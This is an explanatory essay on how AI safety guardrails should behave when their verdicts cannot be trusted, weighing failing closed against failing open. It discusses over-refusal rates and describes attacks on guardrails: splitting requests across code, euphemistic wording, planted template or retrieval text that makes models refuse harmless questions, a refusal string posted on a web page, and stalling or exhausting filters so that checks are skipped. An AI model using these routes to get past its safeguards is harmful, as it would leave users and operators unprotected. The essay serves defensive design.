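# What an AI safety filter should do when it cannot trust its own judgment

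## What a guardrail is and how it can be out of its depth

A guardrail is an automatic filter, usually a trained classifier, that judges an AI system's inputs or outputs and acts on the verdict. When a person types a request to a chatbot, the guardrail scores it for harm and, depending on the score, either passes it to the main model or sends the person a refusal. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails, and a separate filter gives them a second chance to catch those requests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with the chip maker NVIDIA, uses "guardrail model" for the classifier that makes the judgment, while Microsoft uses "guardrail" for a named collection of controls, each with a risk to detect, places to scan for it and an action to take. The narrower sense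 matters more when deciding whether to trust a verdict.

Such a filter works best on inputs similar to those its developers trained and tested it on. Its verdict on other inputs may mean very little, so the system needs a rule for handling such verdicts.

Guardrails differ in what they read. An input guard reads the request before the main model runs, which also saves the cost of answering a request that the system would refuse anyway. An output guard reads the answer, and can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request. Each misses harm that is visible only in the half of the conversation it doesn't read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, and others who got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings"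 in its answer. The paper's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in batches as the model produces it, always together with the request. Testers found 2 serious breaches of it in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for a system with separate input and output guards. That is about half the rate, though the number of breaches is small, and the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

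### From a score to a verdict

The classifier outputs a number, say between 0 and 1. The system blocks the request if the number is at or above a threshold and otherwise lets it through. Some products use grades instead. As of October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described a filter that graded content at four severity levels and let customers choose the level at which it acted.

The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false refusal blocks a harmless request, and a missed harm lets a harmful request or answer through. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but adds false refusals, and raising it does the opposite. Neither change makes the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a system tends to make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models as moderators on the same set of roughly 1,400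 items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

Developers usually set the threshold using a sample of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues chose one at which their classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. A developer may block much more when the stakes are high. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost all biology questions, knowing that most people asking them meant no harm. It later redrew the classifier's boundary, which cut interventions on biology by about 85% in its own testing. In both cases, the measured error rates hold only for inputs that resemble the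 sample used to measure them.

### When the input is unlike the training data

Suppose a user asks a general-purpose assistant, in Swahili, which household products react with the pesticide in an old tin, and what the reaction gives off. The user might be a farmer clearing out a shed or someone who wants to make a poisonous gas. The guardrail's training data was nearly all English, with a few hundred Swahili sentences, none of them about chemistry. It gives the question a harm score of 0.04, below the threshold of 0.5, so the question passes.

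A guardrail is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The developers may have checked that about four in a hundred English requests with a score of 0.04 turn out to be harmful. Nobody has checked this for Swahili, so a score of 0.04 there could correspond to almost any rate of harmful requests.

This gap between the inputs of training and the inputs of actual use is called distribution shift, and the Swahili question is an off-distribution input. Besides a new language, *UniGuard* (2026) distinguishes several other ways an input can be off-distribution for a guardrail: a kind of interface absent from training, a familiar interface with a new data format, a policy that the customer supplies, a new subject area, and a new combination of individually familiar elements. A new language is probably the easiest of these to detect, since ordinary software can usually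 identify Swahili, while a strange combination of familiar elements has no such label.

Vendors are fairly open about the language problem. Amazon warns its cloud customers in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". Microsoft said on a 2024 page that it had trained and tested its main text filters on eight languages, none of them African, and that quality might vary in others.

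New wording within one language can harm a guardrail's performance as much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from published collections and 33.8% on the new ones, whereas Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as corporate or research work, so their difficulty as well as their novelty could explain the drop. The set of new prompts is small, but a fall of 57 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

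A similar problem arises in screening chemical compounds. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, tested a similarity-based screen on past decisions to bring compounds under legal control, letting it use only the compounds regulated before each decision. The screen flagged 57 of 58 newly controlled compounds whose core structure had appeared on earlier lists, but only 33 of 49 whose core structure was new.

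### Unavailable, undecided, or facing the unfamiliar

Engineers' discussions of what a filter should do "on failure" often run together conditions that have little in common.

The guardrail may be unavailable because the classifier has crashed, the check has run past its time limit, or the input is too long to process. There is then no score, and the surrounding software can detect that immediately. Under Microsoft's 2024 rule for its service, a request would complete without filtering if the filter was down or too slow, and the result would include an error message so that the developer could find out.

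A guardrail's score may fall close to its threshold, such as 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5. The guardrail has not malfunctioned, and because the score reveals a close case, a system can treat requests differently when their scores fall within a set band around the threshold.

The input may also be unfamiliar, like the Swahili question. The classifier runs normally and returns a score far from the threshold, which looks no different from a 0.04 based on thousands of similar examples. Some unfamiliar inputs score near the threshold, so the rule for close cases catches them, but the rest are harder to detect. An outage produces an error code and a close case produces a middling score, but detecting unfamiliarity requires a separate off-distribution detector. It scores how unusual an input is, whether or not the input looks harmful, and it also makes mistakes. Unfamiliarity is therefore the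 hardest of these conditions to handle, and the choice of response depends on it most.

A guardrail can rank requests well by risk and still assign high confidence to wrong verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures this as the share of test items that a guardrail misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. It reports a substantially higher share for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, than for the paper's own design.

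The best evidence on language comes from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 decision models on the same items in English and 13 other languages. Decision models are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, while confidence fell by only 1.8. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the share of wrong answers roughly doubled. The gap was widest on safety questions in Swahili, where accuracy fell 11.6 points more than confidence. The true figures may be worse, because a language model translated a fifth of the non-English items, and the tested models did better on such translations than on human ones.

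Even in Tamil, though, confidence in that study still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one about 85% of the time, against nearly 90% in English. This measure is called the AUROC, and chance would give 50%, or 0.5. Other tests have produced results much closer to chance. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in African languages for seven models on general knowledge questions, although some of that gap arises because the questions are harder for the models in those languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested how well guard models rank hateful statements without slurs above harmless look-alikes. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard reached 0.84 in English and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin script. It missed 77% of the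 hateful statements in that Hindi, against 9% in English. It also flagged slightly fewer harmless statements than in English, so a report on false refusals alone would have suggested that it served Hindi speakers well. These models were built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech, so the exact figures may not apply to their intended use.

An experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closest to the Swahili question. They took chemistry requests about 13 risky compounds and 13 controls, reworded them in 16 ways, including translation into Welsh, Swahili, Khmer and Uzbek, and tested three guardrails on them. Nemotron Content Safety admitted 99.0% of the requests in both groups. GPT-OSS Safeguard admitted 90.9% of the risky requests and 92.8% of the controls. Llama Guard admitted more of the risky requests (74.0%) than of the controls (65.9%), the opposite of what a guardrail should do.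 Under one input format it blocked every translated request, risky or not, so a test using only risky requests would have made it look perfect. The groups are small and the results depend on the instructions and format, but they show that a guardrail out of its depth may fail by blocking everything as easily as by admitting everything.

Guardrails are not always weaker in rare languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of chat models in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, though they measured the models' own refusals, not separate filters. It would still be a mistake to treat the Swahili question as dangerous because of its language. The language makes the filter's verdict less informative, but it doesn't make the question less likely to be the farmer's.

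### Abstaining, and what it buys

A guardrail can abstain, which means declining to give a verdict on a case. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a guardrail receives 1,000 requests and would get 80 of them wrong. It abstains on the 200 where its confidence is lowest, which include 60 of the 80 errors. Coverage is then 80%, and selective risk, the error rate on automated decisions, falls from 8% to 2.5% (20 errors in 800 cases). Now suppose it also receives 100 requests in Swahili, scores them all with high confidence, above the cut-off for abstaining, and gets 30 wrong. Selective risk more than doubles to 5.6% (50 errors in 900 cases), but somebody watching only coverage would see a slight improvement, from 80% to 82% (900 of 1,100 cases).

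Abstaining when confidence is low works where confidence ranks errors well. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the items, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the other half was 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all items, but OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% wrong. Du and colleagues repaired the confidence threshold for individual languages by resetting it with 500 labelled items in each. This brought accuracy back to 94.9% on average, but keeping it at 95% in Tamil meant deciding only 60% of cases, compared with 85% in English. The method also requires someone to know in advance which language will appear and to label examples in it.

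### What can happen instead of a verdict

Whatever the system does when the guardrail's ordinary verdict is not to be relied on is its fallback. For the Swahili question there are five candidates:

- The system can fail closed, which means blocking the question.
- It can fail open, which means letting the question through to the main model, perhaps with a check afterwards.
- It can escalate the question to a human reviewer, who decides in the guardrail's place.
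- It can escalate to a stronger and costlier model, in an arrangement called a cascade when a cheap judge screens everything first.
- It can give reduced service, meaning an answer with less detail, capability or permission than normal, sometimes from a weaker fallback model.

Most deployed fallbacks respond to suspicion or an outage, not to unfamiliarity. The cascade of Cunningham and colleagues passes about a tenth of traffic to its second stage because the first stage flags it as suspicious. Anthropic reroutes a biology question from Fable 5 to a less capable model, Opus 5, when a classifier fires. Microsoft's 2024 rule covered a filter that was down or late. The prototype of Shao and colleagues comes closer to responding to unfamiliarity. It holds some requests for review when the evidence about a compound is incomplete or when two readings of the request conflict, but they have yet to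 test it with live laboratory tools.

Evidence from these systems is therefore only partly relevant to the question. It can show a fallback's drawbacks and how attackers respond to it. It is much less useful for predicting how the same fallback would perform if a measure of unfamiliarity triggered it, because the fallback would receive a different mix of requests. The Swahili question, for example, has a harm score of 0.04 and the guardrail is working, so it would trigger neither a fallback designed for suspicious requests nor one designed for outages.

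## Blocking when in doubt

A system that fails closed refuses the Swahili question about the old pesticide tin, whether the farmer or the would-be poisoner asks it. The argument for this is that a wrong refusal usually does less damage than a wrong answer and is easier to find afterwards.

The idea dates back to at least 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, proposed eight principles for controlling who may use the files and programs on a shared computer. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that nobody has access until a rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in.

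The principle rests on the likely effects of a mistake. A mistake in a list of people allowed to read a file will probably shut out someone entitled to read it, who will complain, whereas a mistake in a list of people forbidden to read it will probably let in the wrong person, who won't complain. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore regard wrongful refusal as the safe failure, since it will be "quickly detected", while wrongful access "may go unnoticed in normal use".

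Most guardrails, like the list of forbidden people, let through anything that doesn't look harmful, as happened with the Swahili question. A guardrail that fails closed on unfamiliar inputs would block them by default.

The point about complaints is weaker for a public chatbot than for the airline agents and warehouse managers in Saltzer and Schroeder's examples. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, an engineer's blog post, argues that blocked users rarely report the problem and instead rephrase, retry or leave. The post offers no data, but the claim is plausible. A Swahili speaker who gets a refusal in English has less reason than most users to write to customer support.

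A better version of the argument relies on sampling requests rather than on complaints. Suppose a guardrail handles a million requests, blocks 2,000 of them (1,500 wrongly) and misses 100 harmful ones. A reviewer who reads 20 blocked requests at random will find about 15 false refusals, but would have to read about 10,000 of the requests that passed to find one missed harm. False refusals are therefore easy to find if somebody looks, but according to the same blog post, teams that monitor their guardrails almost always look only for missed harms.

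Some harms are also irreversible. An operator can correct a false refusal by answering late, but nobody can take back instructions for making a poisonous gas. Saltzer and Schroeder thought a reliable record of a breach could stand in for preventing it in some cases, such as a tactical plan that its owners can replace once they know it has leaked. A record wouldn't help in the same way with the gas instructions, because they are just as dangerous after the leak is discovered.

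Irreversibility matters even more when an AI system acts as an agent, because it can delete files or send payments. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's guidance page *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers to check each proposed action against an approved scope, deny unauthorized ones, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and "fail closed when review is unavailable". The advice to fail closed is narrower than a general rule of blocking when in doubt, because it applies when the reviewer is missing, while ambiguous cases go to a person.

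Even the narrow rule makes the product's availability depend on its guardrail. If the main model and the guardrail each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently, a product that fails closed works only about 99% of the time, which roughly doubles its downtime.

### Modelling only safe use

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply the principle to the whole of a guardrail's judgment. Their system, T3, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, trains on no harmful examples. It learns what ordinary safe requests look like and treats anything far from them as suspect, so unfamiliarity is itself the ground for blocking. It works as follows:

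1. The developers collect a reference set of safe requests, about 40,000 in the main experiments.
2. Three text encoders each turn every request into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. T3 draws a ball around each reference request, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It draws a similar ball around each new request, reaching the *k*-th nearest of the other new requests.
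4. For each new request it computes four numbers per encoder. *Precision* is 1 if the request falls inside any reference ball and 0 if it doesn't. *Density* is the number of reference balls that contain it, divided by *k* times the size of the reference set. *Recall* is the share of reference requests inside the new request's own ball, and *coverage* is 1 if that ball contains any reference request at all.
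5. A statistical model, fitted only to the twelve numbers that safe requests produce, gives each new request an anomaly score. T3 flags the request if the score passes a threshold.

Ganguly and colleagues also prove that with *m* reference requests and *n* new ones from the same source, recall averages *k/n* and density averages 1/*m*, while average precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows. They show that if a share α of harmful requests falls where safe requests never do, the average precision of harmful requests approaches 1 − α. A harmful request that lands among safe ones still gets a precision of 1, so detecting it depends on the other measures.

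The paper's main figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The text instead describes them as the share of safe prompts that T3 wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones, but the published numbers don't fit that description. One test used 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, and its reported 22.17% equals 133 out of 600, while no whole number out of 1,500 gives that percentage. Another used 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, and its 4.35% equals 2 out of 46.

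The table shows the results on that reading for one of T3's two variants, next to the paper's best competing result for each test. Perspective API is a commercial moderation service, and PolyGuard and Llama Guard are guardrail models.

| Test | Harmful prompts T3 missed | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
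| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench (harmful requests against harmless look-alikes) | 25.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard 3) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |

The excellent result on OffensEval is hard to interpret because the test included no harmless social media posts. In most of these tests, the harmful items came from the named collection and the safe ones came from T3's usual mixture of requests to assistants. A harmless post might look as unlike those requests as an offensive one does, so T3 may partly have been detecting social media posts.

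The language results have the same problem. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one collection of toxic prompts, but the paper doesn't score harmless text separately by language. A detector that flagged everything in Hindi could score just as high, so the result is weak evidence of how T3 would treat the farmer.

OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe prompts resemble its harmful ones. T3 had the highest AUROC there, 0.93, though Llama Guard 3 missed fewer harmful prompts at the 5% setting. However, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept an unusual kind of harmless request when it has examples of that kind, but it has no such examples for an off-distribution input.

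A 5% rate of false refusals is also high, about fifty times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifier.

T3 has two further limits in deployment. Its recall and coverage measures compare a new request with other new requests, so they need a batch. When Ganguly and colleagues removed those two measures, the share of missed harm on four tests rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. T3 also depends on clean reference data. On a dataset whose "safe" examples contained a lot of profanity, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a slower judge that reasons about cases near the boundary, rather than blocking on unfamiliarity alone.

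### Making the guardrail block other people

Saltzer and Schroeder list three kinds of security violation, one of which is preventing authorized users from using the system. If a guardrail fails closed, an attacker can do this by making other people's harmless input look suspicious.

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), first posted in October 2024, demonstrated the attack on the guardrails of that time. Many applications insert each user's request into a stored template before sending it. The paper assumes an attacker who can alter that template, through a software flaw or by tricking the user into adopting a bad one. The attacker adds text to the template, so the guardrail receives it with every request. An automated search made the text short and obscure enough for a person to overlook. The test requests were harmless questions about mathematics, programming,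 logic and general knowledge.

Llama Guard 3 blocked 97.4% of the harmless requests when they contained inserted text that averaged 30 characters and used only English words. The search that found this text used the guardrail's internal parameters. A search that could only send queries and read the replies still got 85.1% of the requests blocked. The same kind of search succeeded 52.7% of the time against GPT-3.5's built-in refusals and only 15.5% against GPT-4o's. Text optimized against Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing defences on the guardrails. With either one, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

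These models are old, but later work makes it doubtful that better models solve the problem, despite the GPT-4o figures. It also shows an easier way to attack. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. Without touching the victim's software, the attacker places alarming text where the system will retrieve it, for example on a public web page, and the model then refuses the user's harmless question. Across eight models, the attack without knowledge of the retrieval software blocked between 65% and 97% of targeted questions on one dataset, and between 25% and 69% on the other two. GPT-4 refused 79% on the first dataset and about 25% on each of the others. These were the models' own refusals, so a separate guardrail might behave differently.

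*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) helps explain why harmless text can lead to a refusal. During safety training, models learn to associate refusal with harmless cues that happen to occur in harmful examples, and those cues alone can later trigger a refusal.

A real case followed in 2026. Anthropic had published a test string that always made its model Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on a blog kept by an AI agent, reports that somebody put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, after which every session that fetched the page ended. This is a single account from a weak source, but Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, records the technique in malware and notes that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. Because the string was a deliberate trigger,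 the case is not evidence of how often classifiers make mistakes, but it shows that an attacker may need little access.

The newest version of the attack delays the filter's verdict. Some guardrails for agents are language models that write out an analysis before each verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made such guardrails write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. In one experiment, an agent had to complete ten tasks in an online shop, and the guardrail had 30 seconds to judge each action. When the system blocked every action the guardrail had not judged in time, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five on the site without the planted text. When the system let late actions through, a payment went ahead without review.

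The planted text can also slow down agents that never read it. In a test where several agents shared one guardrail, a single affected agent occupied it for more than 12 minutes. The others waited about two minutes each, and the system's throughput fell by 23%.

None of these experiments used a guardrail that blocks inputs because they are unfamiliar. Such a guardrail would probably be easier to attack, because almost any strange text might set it off, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to find text that the filter associated with harm.

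### Limiting the damage

A system could instead block only the suspicious item and continue the session. It could check each retrieved document separately, discard any that trigger the guardrail, and answer from the others. This would deal with much of what Suo and colleagues found, and with the Wikipedia page. The system would also need to handle conversation history carefully. *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, a summary of Frichette's article, explains that refusals continued as long as the string stayed in the history that the application sent back with each request. In 2025 Anthropic told developers in its documentation to reset the conversation after a refusal, which removes the string along with the rest of the conversation.

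Blocking individual items fails if someone has altered the template, because every item then contains the planted text. It also lets someone hide a document from an automated reader by planting a trigger in it. It is still far better than blocking a whole account. Under OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity models, an entire organization can lose access over suspicious traffic if it hasn't given each user a separate identifier. One malicious customer of a company's chatbot could then cut off all the others. With identifiers, OpenAI can restrict only that user, after human review and warnings.

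The system can also state its reason for refusing. Anthropic's current documentation describes refusals that carry a category and an explanation, and OpenAI returns a specific error code. A reason doesn't restore the service, but it helps the victim find the cause. If a user's mathematics questions all come back marked as violent crime, something has probably tampered with them. A reason may also help the farmer, who could try again in English if told that the system couldn't judge questions in Swahili. However, it also gives information to an attacker who is trying to get harmful requests through.

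Appeals can help wrongly blocked users who have time to wait. OpenAI customers who think their access was wrongly limited can contact support to have it restored before a seven-day period ends. This is useful to a security researcher whose legitimate work looked suspicious, but too slow for someone with a leaking tin of pesticide. It also does little against text planted to trigger the guardrail, because the text will trigger it again after a successful appeal. Appeals also give the operator confirmed examples of false refusals, but these will be few and unrepresentative if most blocked users leave without complaining.

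The remaining reply is to fail closed only where the possible harm is severe. If the system judges severity by the guardrail's reading of the text, an attacker can plant text that resembles a severe category, and Zhang and colleagues started their search from explicitly harmful prompts. The limit is much harder to manipulate if it depends on what the system is about to do, because planted text that changes a classifier's score still can't turn a product search into a payment. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* recommends choosing the failure mode separately for each part of a product, weighing the harm from a missed block against the harm from a false outage. In the shop that Zhou and colleagues built, a rule that blocked only unreviewed payments would have let the agent keep searching and browsing while the checkout was stuck, although they didn't test such a rule.

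Blocking therefore works best for a short list of irreversible actions that ordinary software can recognize without reading the surrounding text. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such list, because the danger is in the content of its answers. To block only unfamiliar questions about dangerous chemicals, the filter would first have to recognize the farmer's Swahili question as one of them.

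## Letting the request through and checking afterwards

A system that fails open sends the Swahili question to the main model, as a system without an off-distribution detector would. But the detector's warning lets the operator record the question and check it properly later.

### The case for failing open

The guardrail is rarely the only protection. The main model is trained to refuse many harmful requests, an output guard may check the answer, and the provider may monitor each account for abuse. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 unfamiliar requests in a month, 20 of them harmful, and the main model refuses 15 of those 20. If the guardrail lets all the requests through, the chatbot gives 5 harmful answers. Blocking them all prevents those 5 answers but also blocks 9,980 harmless requests. Few operators would accept that many false refusals if the 5 answers contained only insults.

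Those figures are invented, but most unfamiliar requests probably are harmless, since people use rare languages and ask about obscure products for ordinary reasons. In 2026, a developer building a quotation system for industrial safety equipment reported on the Microsoft Q&A forum that the filter on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had blocked a routine product query. The developer suspected that a chemical term in the product's name had triggered the filter.

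Some users also need an answer at once. A correct answer tomorrow won't help the farmer much if the tin is already leaking, and the same is true for people in distress. In November 2025, another developer on Microsoft Q&A wanted an agent to respond to messages about self-harm, and learned that Azure's filters might block or cut off the exchange and that customers couldn't fully disable them.

The best real example of the harm caused by failing closed comes from Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites. In November 2025 it sent out a faulty update to the machine-learning classifier it uses to spot bots. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its network had significant failures for about two hours and ten minutes, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare concluded that its software should have let the traffic pass with a default classification. Under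 procedures it adopted by 2026, the software keeps using the last bot-detection settings that worked, and fails open if those are missing. Cloudflare decided case by case whether its other products should fail open or closed.

Google reached a similar conclusion after an outage in June 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report, which traced the outage to a new usage-quota check that lacked proper error handling. Google promised to rebuild the system so that requests continue when a check fails. Congdon (2025) calls this change wise in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*.

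In both cases, a failed check does limited damage. Two hours of extra bots or unmetered requests are a nuisance, but one good answer about poisonous gas could kill someone. Cloudflare's preferred remedy also doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs. Going back to an older classifier helps when the new one is broken, but the older one is no better at judging requests in Swahili.

### What products do when a check fails

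Several Google products can use Model Armor, a guardrail service that Google sells. For one of these products, Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* offers two settings, FAIL_OPEN and FAIL_CLOSED, for requests that Model Armor fails to process. If the customer chooses neither, the product rejects these requests.

Another Google product does the opposite with the same guardrail, Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the platform skips screening and continues when Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. Google acknowledges that this "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

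Skipping a filter may leave fewer layers of protection than the customer expects. A customer who attaches Model Armor to a request through a template can't also specify the platform's own safety filters for that request. If the platform then skips Model Armor, the main model's training may be the only protection left. Customers who use project-wide settings instead can run both sets of filters.

*Content filtering overview* keeps Microsoft's 2024 rule of letting requests through when the filter is down or late. The response carries the ordinary success code, so a developer who doesn't check the filter's results for an error message will treat an unscreened answer as one that passed the filter. Microsoft lists this check as a best practice.

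The default in OpenAI's guardrail library is even easier to overlook. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check can't run, for example because the developer entered an invalid model name, the library reports that the guardrail did not trigger and the application carries on. OpenAI calls this mode "Fail-Safe", which is close to the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by fail-safe defaults. A stricter mode, "Fail-Secure", raises an error instead. MuleSoft's gateway, which can send traffic to a Microsoft moderation service, is stricter by default. It rejects a request if the service fails or exceeds a time limit, normally five seconds, unless the customer switches on an option called "Fail Open".

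These settings all cover outages, so none would affect the Swahili question. Few products have a setting for unfamiliar inputs. Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing but offers no option to treat requests outside its filter's eight tested languages as unscreened. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says that Model Armor doesn't decode or inspect encoded text and judges each message without the conversation around it. A request that is encoded, or that is harmful only in context, could therefore get an ordinary clean result.

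Developers can build part of the missing setting themselves. When an application calls Google Cloud's Model Armor directly, the application decides whether to block or allow the request. It could first identify the request's language, then mark the verdict as unreliable if the developer hasn't tested Model Armor in that language.

### How later checks work

The shortest delay between showing an answer and checking it is a few seconds. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode in which the user sees each piece of an answer as soon as it is ready, while the guardrail scans in the background and blocks the rest once it finds a problem. In a ten-piece answer, if the guardrail finds a dangerous step in the third piece just after the sixth has appeared, it blocks only the last four. By default, the service holds each piece until the scan is complete.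 When Microsoft introduced an asynchronous filter in 2023, it restricted the feature to approved customers because users might see some harmful content before the filter detected it.

Other checks track an account's behaviour over time. Microsoft's abuse monitoring on Azure uses how often its classifiers find harmful content in a customer's traffic and how severe that content is. Authorized employees may then review what it flags. Someone who asks about poisonous gas fifty times in different ways is much less likely to escape notice than someone who asks once.

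Checking afterwards works only if the later check can recognize the harm. After an outage, the operator can run the repaired filter over the requests it didn't screen. If the problem was an unfamiliar input, rerunning the same classifier won't help, because the Swahili question will score 0.04 again. The later check needs a different judge, such as a reviewer who speaks Swahili or a stronger model. Using that judge later instead of at once means that the user doesn't have to wait and the operator can check a sample instead of every case.

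Later enforcement also makes mistakes. In May 2026 a customer using free startup credits complained on Microsoft Q&A about losing access to Azure's OpenAI service. A moderator explained that abuse detection had temporarily blocked the customer's resource, and that unusual-looking patterns can trigger such blocks. An advice service for Swahili-speaking farmers might well produce patterns that look unusual and be blocked for the same reason.

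### When an attacker causes the failure

The main objection to failing open is that an attacker can remove the guardrail by making it fail. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, made this argument about intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of attack in copies of the traffic on a network. Because these systems handle only copies, the traffic keeps flowing when they stop working. Ptacek and Newsham therefore called them inherently "fail-open", whereas a good firewall cuts the network off when it crashes. An attacker who crashes the detector, or starves it of memory or processing time, can attack the rest of the network as if the detector weren't there.

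Ptacek and Newsham expected a smart intruder to attack the detector first. They tested their attacks on four of the most popular products of the time, and all four were vulnerable to every class of attack in the paper. They thought crashes were easy to fix once someone had found the bug, but they saw no easy way to stop an attacker from exhausting a detector's resources, because there are many different resources to use up.

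Operators will underestimate this risk if they assume that harmful requests coincide with outages only by chance. On that assumption, a guardrail that is down 0.5% of the time will miss about 5 in every 1,000 harmful requests. But an attacker who can cause or detect an outage can send every request during it.

For AI guardrails, the equivalent attacks use up the filter's capacity with traffic or give it material that takes too long to analyse. The second kind let a payment go through without review in the online shop that Zhou and colleagues built, once the guardrail was running late. Capacity limits can be fairly low. By default, Google Cloud allows each project 1,200 calls to Model Armor a minute. An application that screens both the request and the answer uses two calls per exchange, so it reaches the limit at 600 exchanges a minute. A popular product could exceed that on a busy day without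 any attack. Google's Agent Platform still reports quota errors when Model Armor is set to block. This is a sensible exception to its usual practice of continuing without the check, because outsiders can easily push up the number of calls.

Ptacek and Newsham's evasion attack is a closer analogy for unfamiliar inputs. The attacker sends traffic that the destination computer accepts but the detector discards, so the detector keeps running but misses the content. The equivalent attack on an AI safety filter is a request in a form that the main model can interpret but the filter can't.

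Letting a doubtful request through does no extra damage if the filter would have passed it anyway, but it is dangerous if the filter would have blocked it. If a warning that the request is unfamiliar cancels a high harm score, an attacker can get a blocked request through by making it strange enough to trigger the warning. A system that fails open should therefore keep any block the filter would have made and use the warning only to mark doubtful passes for a later check. This rule doesn't help harmless users when the filter wrongly blocks requests it can't judge reliably, as Llama Guard did with translated requests in one of Shao and colleagues' tests.

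### Reducing what gets through

Operators can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, only where a missed harm would be minor. The filter can't assess how serious a request is during an outage, so operators have to decide in advance for each product or feature. For example, they could let requests through to a tool that summarizes meeting notes but block them for a chemistry assistant. Using separate filters for separate harms also helps, because the others can keep running when one fails.

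A filter that is described as always on may still not run during an outage. Google doesn't let customers turn off Model Armor's filter for child sexual abuse material, but the Agent Platform skips Model Armor entirely when it can't reach the service, presumably including that filter. When an input is unfamiliar, a filter can still name a category of harm, but the category is no more trustworthy than its score.

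The system should also record every unscreened request. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide for developers, points out that a normal answer from Google's platform doesn't prove that the screening ran, and recommends logging skipped checks separately from checks that found no problem. The record needs to include the text so that it can be checked later, because vendors may not keep a copy. Microsoft doesn't store requests or answers for the purposes of content filtering, and Google Cloud discards what Model Armor has analysed unless the customer turns on logging.

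Keeping the text intrudes on users' privacy, since the log will include messages from people who wrote about self-harm or their health during an outage. Storing only the unscreened conversations, and deleting them once somebody has checked them, would limit the intrusion.

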